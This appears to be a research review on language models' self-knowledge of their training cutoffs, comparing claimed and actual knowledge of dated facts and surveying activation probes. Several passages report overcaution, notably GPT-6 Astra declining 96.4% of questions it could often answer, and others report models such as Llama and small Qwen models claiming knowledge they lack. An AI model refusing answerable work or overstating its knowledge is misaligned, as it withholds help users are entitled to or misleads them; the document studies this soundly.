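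Each model first picks a value from a list. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. In a separate prompt, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The model therefore has to choose a value even when it says it does not know the value, whereas refusals, like those in the company revenue test, don't show what it would have answered.

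A model can answer some questions correctly without remembering the facts. Many economic figures change little from month to month, so picking the option nearest to the previous month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts. The researchers leave those facts out when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they average accuracy over the three possible outcomes, and a model that always picks "unchanged" scores only one third. This leaves 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing scores about 27%. A model could still do somewhat better by extending a trend.

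### How much models claim to know

Qian and colleagues' headline result is that GPT-5 is right on 76% of facts but claims to know only 38%. The 76% is for the 1,340 controlled facts, while the 38% is for all 2,226. Their separate counts for facts before and after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts.

Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. A model that knew half the facts, claimed exactly those and guessed the rest would be right on about 64%, and it would look as if it knew more than it claimed. If a model either knows a value or guesses at random, the share it knows is roughly:

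$$\text{share known}\approx\frac{\text{accuracy}-0.27}{1-0.27}$$

The table applies this formula to the controlled facts. The shares known and claimed are estimates from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Share known | Share claimed | Accuracy on claimed facts | Accuracy on disclaimed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
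| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

When claims and knowledge are compared on the same facts, after correcting for lucky guesses, only GPT-5 clearly knows more than it claims. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claim about as much as they know, and Llama claims more than twice as much as it knows. Qian and colleagues conclude instead that most of these models know more than they claim. The estimates are rough because a model can know a value only approximately, for example that inflation was around 3%.

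Claiming to know the right share of facts is no use if the model is wrong about which facts it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2 claims to know almost exactly the share it seems to know, but it is wrong on 35% of the facts it claims to know and right on 48% of those it says it doesn't know. GPT-4o's claims are a much better guide to which facts it knows.

Two small Qwen models do worst. They report knowing roughly 70% of all the facts, but their accuracy on the controlled facts is 36% and 37%.

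### Where the claims stop

To find where a model's knowledge ends, Qian and colleagues set a threshold halfway between chance, *C*, and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, *B*:

$$T=C+\tfrac12(B-C)$$

A model that was right on 83% of the 2015–2020 facts would have an accuracy threshold of 55%. Its knowledge ends in the last quarter when its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above that threshold. Its claims end in the last quarter when its claim rate stays above half its 2015–2020 rate.

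| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Date the model gives when asked | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 controlled facts from after September 2024, and its accuracy on them was 33%. This is close to a perfect result on a test of whether a model knows where its knowledge ends. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o also disclaimed nearly everything after their own knowledge boundaries (96% and 97%).

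Llama's claims of knowledge extended seven quarters past its actual knowledge, and it claimed to know 22% of the facts from after its boundary. The Qwen models scored near chance throughout the period but continued to claim knowledge until 2024.

Some of Llama's early fall in accuracy may come from a change in the questions. For each month before 2021, the researchers used two economic figures, one share price and one Federal Reserve decision. From January 2021, they used up to twelve economic figures, four share prices and one decision. Federal Reserve decisions therefore make up 270 of the 711 controlled facts up to Llama's boundary but only 63 of the 629 after it. Llama was right on 32% of the economic figures and 43% of all controlled facts, so it must have done better on the other kinds, probably the decisions. If so, its accuracy would have dropped in 2021 even without any loss of knowledge.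 Llama did claim to know facts that it often got wrong, but seven quarters may overstate how long this lasted.

GPT-4o's result is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the threshold. The gap between the end of its knowledge and the end of its claims is one quarter when the threshold is halfway up from chance, but six quarters when it is a third of the way up. The same change moves GPT-5's boundaries by at most one quarter.

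When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama for their cutoffs, both gave the dates their developers had published. But their claims to know individual facts dropped off two or three quarters before those dates, so a model's stated cutoff doesn't fully predict which facts it will claim to know.

These boundaries provide little evidence about the thin months just before a cutoff. Each quarter has only about 30 controlled facts, and the method finds the point where claims have roughly halved. It can't show whether GPT-5's claims fell along with its accuracy over the last few months, or stayed high and then stopped.

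### Telling facts apart within a period

GPT-5 was right on 95% of the facts it claimed and 61% of those it disclaimed, a gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap only shows that the model distinguishes periods, because the disclaimed facts include everything after September 2024. To remove this effect, Qian and colleagues calculate the gap separately within each period *p* and then average, weighting by the number of facts in the period, *n_p*:

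$$\text{within-period gap}=\sum_p\frac{n_p}{N}\left(\text{acc}_p^{\text{claimed}}-\text{acc}_p^{\text{disclaimed}}\right)$$

Each period is five years long before 2021 and six months long from then on. The table also shows how often each model disclaimed controlled facts from before its boundary, and how accurate it was on the facts it disclaimed from either side of that boundary.

| Model | Within-period gap (95% interval) | Disclaimed before boundary | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on disclaimed facts after boundary |
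|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.22) | 46% | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.15) | 57% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 (0.32 to 0.45) | 60% | 37% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.34) | 22% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-5's gap falls by almost half, from 0.34 to 0.18, which means much of the information in its claims was about the period. Llama's gap barely changes, from 0.29 to 0.28. None of the four models' intervals includes zero, so all four have at least some ability to tell which facts they know within a period. But the smaller of the two Qwen models has a gap of 0.06, and its interval includes zero.

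Among the facts for which GPT-5 answered "I do not know", it was right on 75% of those from before its boundary and 33% of those from after it. The second figure is not much better than guessing, but the first shows that the disclaimer is a poor sign of ignorance about the earlier years. For GPT-4o and Llama, by contrast, disclaimed facts from before the boundary are nearly as hard as those from after it.

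This doesn't prove that GPT-5 is underconfident, because it may say "I know" only when it is very sure. A well-calibrated model with a 90% threshold would say it didn't know a fact it was 75% sure of, and it would be right on 75% of such facts. GPT-5's 95% accuracy on the facts it claims to know suggests a similarly high threshold. Testing whether its confidence is too low would require asking it for a probability instead of a yes or no.

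The claims also depend heavily on the kind of fact. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of share prices but was right on 59%. GPT-4o claimed to know none and was right on 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Claims were much closer to accuracy for Federal Reserve decisions. A model may have learned that nobody is expected to remember a closing price to the cent, and so deny knowing share prices from any date. This could also produce some of the within-period gap, since a model that claims to know interest-rate decisions but not share prices will have a positive gap if it gets more of the decisions right.

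Models' claims to know a value also change with the question's wording. Qian and colleagues repeated the paired options but asked models to "predict" the value instead of recalling it. Llama's claim rate rose from 48% to 63% and GPT-4o's from 20% to 33%, while GPT-5's barely changed. They then added an instruction to answer as if the date were the end of the month before the one asked about. GPT-5's claim rate fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For example, with the date set to 31 December 2020, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 but "predicted" the exact price, $55.51.

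That drop is a serious problem for anyone testing forecasts, but it is weak evidence about self-knowledge. The model was instructed to answer as it would have on a date when nobody knew the outcome, so "I do not know" was the right answer.

### Declining to answer about 2026

Newer models decline to answer far more often when asked about recent months. Li and colleagues gave five models the 1,800 questions from January to September 2026 in their monthly test of financial knowledge. The models had to pick one of four options in one condition and could also answer "IDK" in the other. Each model answered every question three times in each condition.

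GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it did so 96.4% of the time. It gave about 194 answers out of a possible 5,400, and 98.4% of them were right, which leaves about three wrong.

The last column of the table estimates how accurate each model would have been on the questions it declined to answer. The estimate assumes that a model that answered a question correctly when it could decline would also have done so when it had to choose an answer.

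| Model | Accuracy when forced | Declined when allowed | Accuracy on answers given | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 31% |

Terra, Luna and DeepSeek mostly declined questions they would have had to guess. When forced to answer those questions, they got 30% to 32% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But when they chose to answer, 30% to 48% of their answers were wrong. Astra has the opposite problem of declining too often. It had the highest accuracy when forced to answer, but gave the fewest answers when it had a choice.

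Some of these abstentions are appropriate, because Astra's knowledge runs out during the nine months from January to September 2026, with a measured boundary in June. Li and colleagues don't break the abstentions down by month, but their other results limit how much the boundary can explain. Astra's forced accuracy averaged 62.2% over the 13 months to September 2026 and was 50.2 points lower in the last four of those months than in the first four. Combined with the average of 53.8% for January to September, these figures imply an accuracy of about 81% for September to December 2025, 72% for January to May 2026 and 31% for June to September 2026.

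Astra answered at most 6.5% of the questions from January to May, and that assumes every answer it volunteered was about those months. It therefore declined at least 93% of them, although it could pick the right option about 72% of the time for that period. Declining them all makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Doubt, a rule about dates, or the prompt

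Low confidence is the simplest explanation for Astra's behaviour, but abstaining shows only that a model's confidence was below some threshold. Astra was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered, which suggests that its threshold was extremely high. It may have assigned sensible probabilities to the January questions and declined to answer because 70% wasn't enough. Token probabilities from the forced condition could settle this, but Li and colleagues report only which option each model chose.

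Alternatively, post-training may have taught the model a rule, such as to be wary of anything near or after its cutoff. OpenAI's earlier models already behaved somewhat like this. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tested GPT-4 on 322 questions whose answers can change over time. It abstained on 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and on 79% of those whose answers had stayed the same, so it distinguished the two groups only slightly.

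Zhang and Choi conclude that GPT-4 abstained too often, but their method probably exaggerates the problem. They told the model in the prompt that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that the date was 12 May 2023, and they counted any mention of the cutoff or of real-time information as abstaining. They would therefore count as an abstention a reply that gives the latest basketball champion in the training data and advises the user to check for a newer one. That reply is sensible, because an answer that held from 2018 to 2021 could have changed by 2023.

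A rule of this kind could explain GPT-5's clean stop in September 2024, but it fits Astra less well. A rule tied to Astra's published date of 30 April 2026 would have let it answer questions about January to April. To fit Astra, the rule would need a wider margin or would have to discourage answers about 2026 in general. One could test for a rule by describing the same event with its date, without it, and with a false one. If changing only the date affects how readily the model answers, the model is relying on the date rather than its memory of the event.

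A model can follow a rule about dates without any sense of how much it has learned about a period. Such a rule would work well for events after the cutoff but would not help with a thinly covered decade in the eighteenth century.

Third, the prompt may encourage abstention. Li and colleagues told models that no search was available, and to use "IDK" only when "the available information is insufficient" to choose. They meant the model's own knowledge, but a model might take "available information" to mean documents in the prompt, and there were none. They also ran the GPT models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose instructions may have affected the results.

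Offering models an "Unknown" option can lower their accuracy. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added this option to true-or-false logic questions. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the researchers removed the option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

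But the same change made little difference to questions with four options, the format that Li and colleagues use. On a four-option logic exam, GPT-5.4-nano was right 50.6% of the time without the extra option, close to Astra's forced score, and chose "Unknown" only 5.6% of the time when that option was available. So an extra option alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 96.4%. The comparison is loose, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, while a question about last month's share prices depends on memory.

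The most likely explanation is that Astra has a very high threshold for answering from memory, which the wording of the prompt may have raised further. That would also fit with newer models generally declining to answer more often. But no experiment has distinguished between the three explanations, and they may all contribute.

Older models seem to have had the opposite fault of answering outdated questions too readily. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions they should not answer definitively. One group came from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, and models were supposed to abstain if the answer had changed since the latest of the models' cutoffs. On these questions, the more accurate models were worse at abstaining. Abstaining here is harder than noticing thin knowledge, because a model can know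 a fact well and have no sign that it has since changed. The model can only judge by how often facts of that kind change.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models an average of about 24% worse at abstaining across all kinds of question. The GPT models that Li and colleagues tested are also reasoning models, but they often abstained, though the researchers used a low reasoning setting. The earlier finding may no longer hold for the best models, at least when a prompt explicitly allows them to abstain.

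### What models can judge about older periods

FinDendro directly plots models' claims to know a fact against the fact's date, but its facts begin in 1999. The company revenue test includes refusals for years as far back as 1980. The tests of earlier centuries, such as HiST-LLM, didn't measure confidence.

The nearest evidence for the nineteenth century is *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a different skill. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Many ask a model to write as a particular kind of person would have written at the time, such as a contributor to a theosophical magazine in 1903. The researchers score how well the answer fits that setting.

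They also tested whether models could recognise their own weak answers. They showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1, each paired with the authentic historical text, and asked it to choose the better of the two. The reasoning models all rejected their own answers 71% to 84% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance.

So a model can partly recognize what is wrong with its writing about a period even when it can't do better. But it made this judgement by comparing its writing with the authentic text, which a user would not have. Preferring a genuine passage to an imitation is easier than identifying an imitation on its own. The test also included only weak answers, so it doesn't show how often a model would reject a good one. Underwood and colleagues don't break the result down by date, so it can't show whether models are worse at judging passages for the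 1830s, which have fewer surviving texts, than for the 1920s.

One of their checks did find a clear lack of knowledge. They picked 16 books containing names that were fictional or too obscure to work out, removed such names from 60 passages, and asked four models to fill them in. None of the 240 answers was right. The researchers were checking for memorised text, so they recorded only accuracy. Asking for a confidence score with each name would have been a simple way to see whether the models rated their answers as unlikely to be right.

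Token probabilities are a doubtful substitute for stated confidence here, because style can affect them strongly. Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities that several models assigned to authentic answers and to false or anachronistic ones. On questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the authentic answer the highest probability only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The much smaller historical model Talkie-1930 did so 39.5% of the time. This is probably because modern models assign higher probability to modern phrasing, even when it is wrong for the period. A fair test would therefore ask about every century in the same modern wording, use questions with short answers such as names or years, and record confidence and accuracy for each century.

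## What probes of internal activations show

A model's claims about what it knows depend on its prompt and post-training, so some researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Activations contain good information about dates and some information about whether the model recognises a name. Hardly anyone has checked whether this recognition signal is weaker for periods with little training text.

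### How researchers fit and test a probe

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. A probe is a simple predictor that takes such a list, *h*, as its input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

Researchers fit a probe without changing the model's parameters. They run many labeled texts through the model, save the activations at a chosen token and layer, and find the weights *w* and constant *b* that best predict the labels. They then test the probe on texts they held back.

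The probe in *Inside-Out* (2025) takes the activations for a question and a candidate answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. It learned from only 2,000 questions, and 1,000 worked almost as well. The training and test questions shared no facts, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising which answers were right.

A probe can also score well by picking up on wording. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looked at two sets of questions that test whether models recognise what nobody knows. A classifier given only word frequencies scored 0.94 on both, so a high probe score on these questions may reflect how people phrase unanswerable questions. A fair test compares the probe with a baseline that uses only wording.

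A probe can beat the baseline by finding information that the model doesn't use. For example, a model that has just processed the name Charlemagne may encode the ninth century even if that doesn't affect its next word. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers remove it from the activations, strengthen it or replace it with the value from another text. If the output changes as predicted, the model was probably using the information.

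### Dates in Llama-2's activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether activations contain dates. They ran names, titles and headlines through the Llama-2 models and saved the activations at the last token of each. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit memorisation:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \|Y-AW\|_2^2+\lambda\|W\|_2^2$$

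*A* has one row of activations per item, *Y* holds the true dates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives R², the share of the variation in dates that the probe explains on held-out items.

| Dataset | Items | Dates covered | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 1000 BCE–2000 CE | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 1950–2020 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
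| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 2010–2020 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

If the headlines are spread evenly over those 11 years, the best result corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 years. That is too coarse to place an event within the last months before a cutoff.

More complex probes did little better, so the dates seem to lie along a roughly straight line in the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark also checked that the probe hadn't just learned a separate label for each century. They left one century at a time out of its training data. For each person tested, they then measured the share of other people whom the probe placed closer to that person's true date than it placed the person. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe transferred less well between types of work, such as from songs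 to films, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

There is some evidence that the models use this information. In the 7B model, the researchers found a neuron whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting that activity to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

But these results are weak evidence about periods where a model's knowledge is thin. The researchers kept only the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, and dropped songs, films and books with few Wikipedia page views, so the probe used only the best-covered part of every period. Some names also suggest an era, as "Blanche of Castile" does, so a model could place a person in roughly the right century without having learned much about them.

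### Two versions of the current year

The year a model treats as current is more closely related to where its knowledge ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured it in two ways and found that different mechanisms produce the two results.

A model's implied year comes from giving it the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on. It is the first year for which "was" and "were" are less likely to come next than "is", "are" and "will". Across 13 base models, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The table shows four of the models, next to estimates from the perplexity of dated Wikipedia articles, the method Cheng and colleagues introduced.

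| Model | End of training data | Implied year | Estimate from perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

The perplexity estimates were off by 2.71 years on average, partly because models such as RedPajama learned Wikipedia mostly from old copies. Adding a month to the tense prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, though the estimate for OLMo2-7B was January 2029.

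The implied year was too early in eight of the 13 models and too late in one. Thin coverage may explain the early years. People write "In 2023 there was" mostly after 2023, so a model whose data end that December has been trained on few such sentences. To check the link with training text, van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and tenses in samples of the data for OLMo2's two stages of pretraining. Counts of exact phrases implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Between the two stages, the models' implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

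The researchers asked OLMo2-1B for the current year in ten different ways. Before post-training, its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of post-training, it always answered 2023, the year its data ends. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training examples, it answered 2223. The year the model states therefore depends heavily on the post-training examples.

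The model also processes the year implied by its verb tense differently from the year it states. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the activations at the year's last token, across many layers, that controlled the tense. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from a different year changed the verb's tense to match. They found no such direction in an untrained network. To study the stated year, they switched off parts of the model and measured how much its answer changed. The parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question, so they found no consistent mechanism.

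An intervention can therefore change the current year a model states without changing the one it implies, or the reverse. The researchers trained a version of OLMo2-1B with system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that gave the year, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the implied year matched in only 1.7% of cases and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models sometimes did better. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its implied year matched in 53.3% of cases. Editing the parameters responsible for tense moved the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight trials, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

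A model's correct statement of the date is therefore weak evidence that it treats recent years as recent in the rest of its output. Putting the date or training cutoff in a system prompt may change the model's statements about its knowledge without changing the tendencies it learned in pretraining.

The implied year is also tied more to written years than to events. Given phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo2 models preferred the past tense even for events after their data ended. When asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the most recent Summer Olympics, the base models gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and the current one 4%. So a model can have a fairly accurate implied year and still give outdated answers as if they were current. Each version of "now" is also a single date, so neither can show that a model's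 knowledge of the 1820s is thinner than its knowledge of the 1920s.

### Are distant years blurred together?

If models represented thinly covered years less distinctly, that might be an internal sign of low density. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most of the models, the ratings fitted best with a formula in which distance shrinks as years recede from a reference year, *R*. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of it:

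$$d_{\mathrm{ref}}(i,j)=\bigl|\log|R-i|-\log|R-j|\bigr|$$

With *R* set to 2025, the formula puts 1990 and 2000 about 14 times as far apart as 1590 and 1600. The researchers chose the reference year themselves. When they instead looked for the point where the models rated neighbouring years as least similar, they found a fairly clear reference year in five of the 12 models, ranging from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

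The activations showed a similar pattern. Linear probes could predict ordinary numerical distance from the early layers, while distance from 2025 became easier to predict in the later ones. Separate embedding models, which turn text into vectors for comparison, also clustered years in the distant past and future. Li, Yao and colleagues suggest that future years look alike because there is little text about distinct events in them.

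The same could be true of the sixteenth century, but the study did not count training text. People might also call 1590 and 1600 similar however much they knew about them. If the density of training text matters, the curve should have bumps, with 1914 and 1918 more distinct than pairs of quieter years at a similar distance from the present. A smooth curve would suggest that the models mainly encode how long ago a year was.

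In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, that connect a year to a fact. They removed connections from three small models to see which connections affected answers to questions about 1999, 2004 and 2009, such as who was president of South Korea. A few heads mattered for dated facts but not for timeless ones. Switching off two of them in Llama-2-7B lowered the average probability of the right dated answer from 29.7% to 25.6% and barely changed the probability of the right answer for timeless facts.

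With these attention heads turned off, the models more often gave an answer from a different year. The heads also responded to indirect dates such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". They seem to help a model choose among answers it has already learned, so they would help little if it had never learned the right one. The right answer kept most of its probability without them, so they are only part of the mechanism.

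The way a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a date can also matter. It may turn "2034" into four separate digits. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events in five languages. They also fitted linear probes to the models' activations for the years 1990 to 2024. In English, models whose activations placed the years closer to a straight line were more accurate (a correlation of 0.77). In Hausa, which has far less training text, that correlation was only 0.10, and splitting dates into more pieces was associated with much lower accuracy on date arithmetic (a correlation of −0.97).

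These are correlations across models, and calculating with dates is different from remembering what happened on them. But tokenisation could still distort a comparison between periods if it keeps "2019" whole and splits "843". Questions should therefore also name periods in words.

### Knowing when is different from knowing how much

These studies concern when something happened or how a model handles dates, but none measures how much a model knows about a period. A model could encode that a king died in 843 but have learned nothing else about his reign. A probe for the date would then succeed, while a probe for how much the model knows about the reign should give a low score.

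A model could use the date to lower its confidence about the whole ninth century without distinguishing the facts it knows from those it doesn't. To find a signal that tracks knowledge rather than dates, researchers have to compare facts from the same period.

### Internal signals of knowing

Kadavath and colleagues' "I know" predictor estimates the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, using only the question. Later researchers have used that chance as a measure of knowledge. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, takes 20 answers to each question and uses the share that are right.

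*No Answer Needed* (2025) fits a linear probe to a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Its data include birth years for thousands of notable people and gold medals from particular Olympic Games. One could therefore sort the results by date, although people born in different centuries also differ in fame.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They called a player, film, song or city "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active for one group than for the other:

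$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}}$$

The best features worked across all four types of name. For instance, the feature for unknown names was active for an invented song called "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also showed that these features affect whether the models answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and removing it made refusals much rarer. The features had almost no correlation with how predictable the next token was, so they don't simply mark unlikely text.

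Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it. A model may recognise a ninth-century kingdom that appeared in only a handful of sentences in its training data, and then invent a name for the kingdom's treasurer.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, linked models' recognition of names to how often those names appear in the training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and replaced real names with invented ones of similar origin. In samples from each type of fact, the median number of appearances ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones. In models with more than two billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9.

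An internal signal of ignorance doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. The models still gave specific answers about invented people, such as a city of birth, when a vaguer answer would have been safer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) similarly found that whether a mathematics problem can be solved and whether the model says so lie along different directions in the activations.

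Srinivas and colleagues compared names with substantial coverage to names with almost none. A thin period contains many names with perhaps five or fifty mentions, and the study doesn't show how the signal changes over that range. They also didn't compare names from different periods.

### Signals on either side of a cutoff

Two studies come closer to testing models by date. Ferrando and colleagues checked their features on 283 songs released after August 2024, the date they gave as the models' cutoff.

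| Share of new songs for which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The models mostly failed to recognise the new songs. But the "unknown" feature stayed inactive for a quarter to almost half of them, perhaps partly because some share a title with an older song. The check also had no matching group of equally obscure songs from before the cutoff, so it doesn't show that the models failed to recognise the new songs because they were recent.

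*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) adds such a group. Of its 784 test questions, 143 are about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it, and 488 are about facts from after it. One of the obscure questions is who won the best actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony.

Of the 153 obscure questions about the period before its cutoff, Qwen3-1.7B got 102 wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about the period after the cutoff, and nearly all began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

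Kazei also fitted probes to the activations just before the model began its answer, and compared the probes with the best of several predictors that did not use the activations. These predictors used the question's wording, length, years and topic, and in some cases its expected difficulty.

| What the probe predicted for Qwen3-1.7B | Gain over the best predictor without activations |
|---|---|
| Whether the question was about the time after the cutoff | 3.0 points |
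| Whether the answer would be right, all questions | 2.4 points |
| Whether the answer would be right, questions from before the cutoff | 3.0 points |
| Whether the answer would be right, obscure questions only | −2.5 points |
| Whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, all such cases | 7.4 points |
| Whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, after the cutoff only | 9.6 points |

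The probe identified questions about the time after the cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but question text alone gave about 95%, mostly because the questions named a year. The probe's accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the model recognises where its knowledge ends. Its advantage in predicting right answers was also within the noise for older facts. It did predict whether the model was about to decline to answer.

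Changing the activations confirmed that this signal controls how an answer begins. When Kazei shifted the activations strongly away from refusing in 30 cases where the model had refused, 23 refusals became wrong answers and five remained refusals, so few of the refusals, if any, had prevented a right answer.

Llama 3.2 3B's activations carried a much stronger signal of whether it knew an answer. On a separate set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, its probe beat the text-based predictors by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei points to post-training, because Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly. That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, and all of them are very small by current standards.

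### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a knowledge probe on some periods and tested it on others while holding the date and the fame of the subject fixed. Researchers could run a version of this experiment on an open model such as OLMo-2 or Pythia.

Researchers would write short-answer questions about several periods, such as who held a certain office. For each question, they would count how often the training data mention the subject and how often the data state the answer. Every period would need the same mix of rare and common subjects, or else a probe could succeed by detecting how well known a subject is. They could follow the method in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, taking 20 answers per question and using the share of correct ones as the label.

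They would then train the probe on, say, the eighteenth and twentieth centuries and test it on the nineteenth century and on the last year before the cutoff. The baselines would be predictors based only on the date, the wording and the subject's fame. Each test period should have several hundred questions, since 400 would keep the standard error of the model's accuracy to at most 2.5 percentage points.

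| Average score falls with accuracy in the thin period | Score separates right from wrong answers within the period | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The signal follows both the period's coverage and individual facts |
| Yes | No | The signal may only reflect the date |
| No | Yes | The model distinguishes some facts but its signal is too high for the period |
| No | No | The probe learned something specific to its training periods |

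This design can't fully separate coverage from date, because a subject from 1820 and an equally famous one from 1920 differ in other ways. One could solve this by training two copies of a small model on the same corpus, after removing most of the text about the 1820s from the first copy's data and most of the text about the 1870s from the second's. Both copies would then get identical questions, so only coverage would differ. If the signal follows coverage, it should be lower for the 1820s in the first copy and for the 1870s in the second.

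The researchers would also need to check that each copy had really learned less about its missing decade. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with training text that stops at 1840, suggests one way to do so. It measures how surprising the model finds year-by-year chronicles, and divides this by the surprise of a modern model on the same text:

$$r_M(S)=\frac{h_M(S)}{h_R(S)}$$

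Here *h* is the average surprise per character on passages *S*, *M* is the model under test and *R* is the modern model. The ratio should rise for years the model has learned little about. But it also rose by 9% to 20% after 1840 for other models trained on older text, whether or not their data ended in 1840. Comparing the two copies would largely avoid this problem, because any change in the style of the chronicles would affect both equally.

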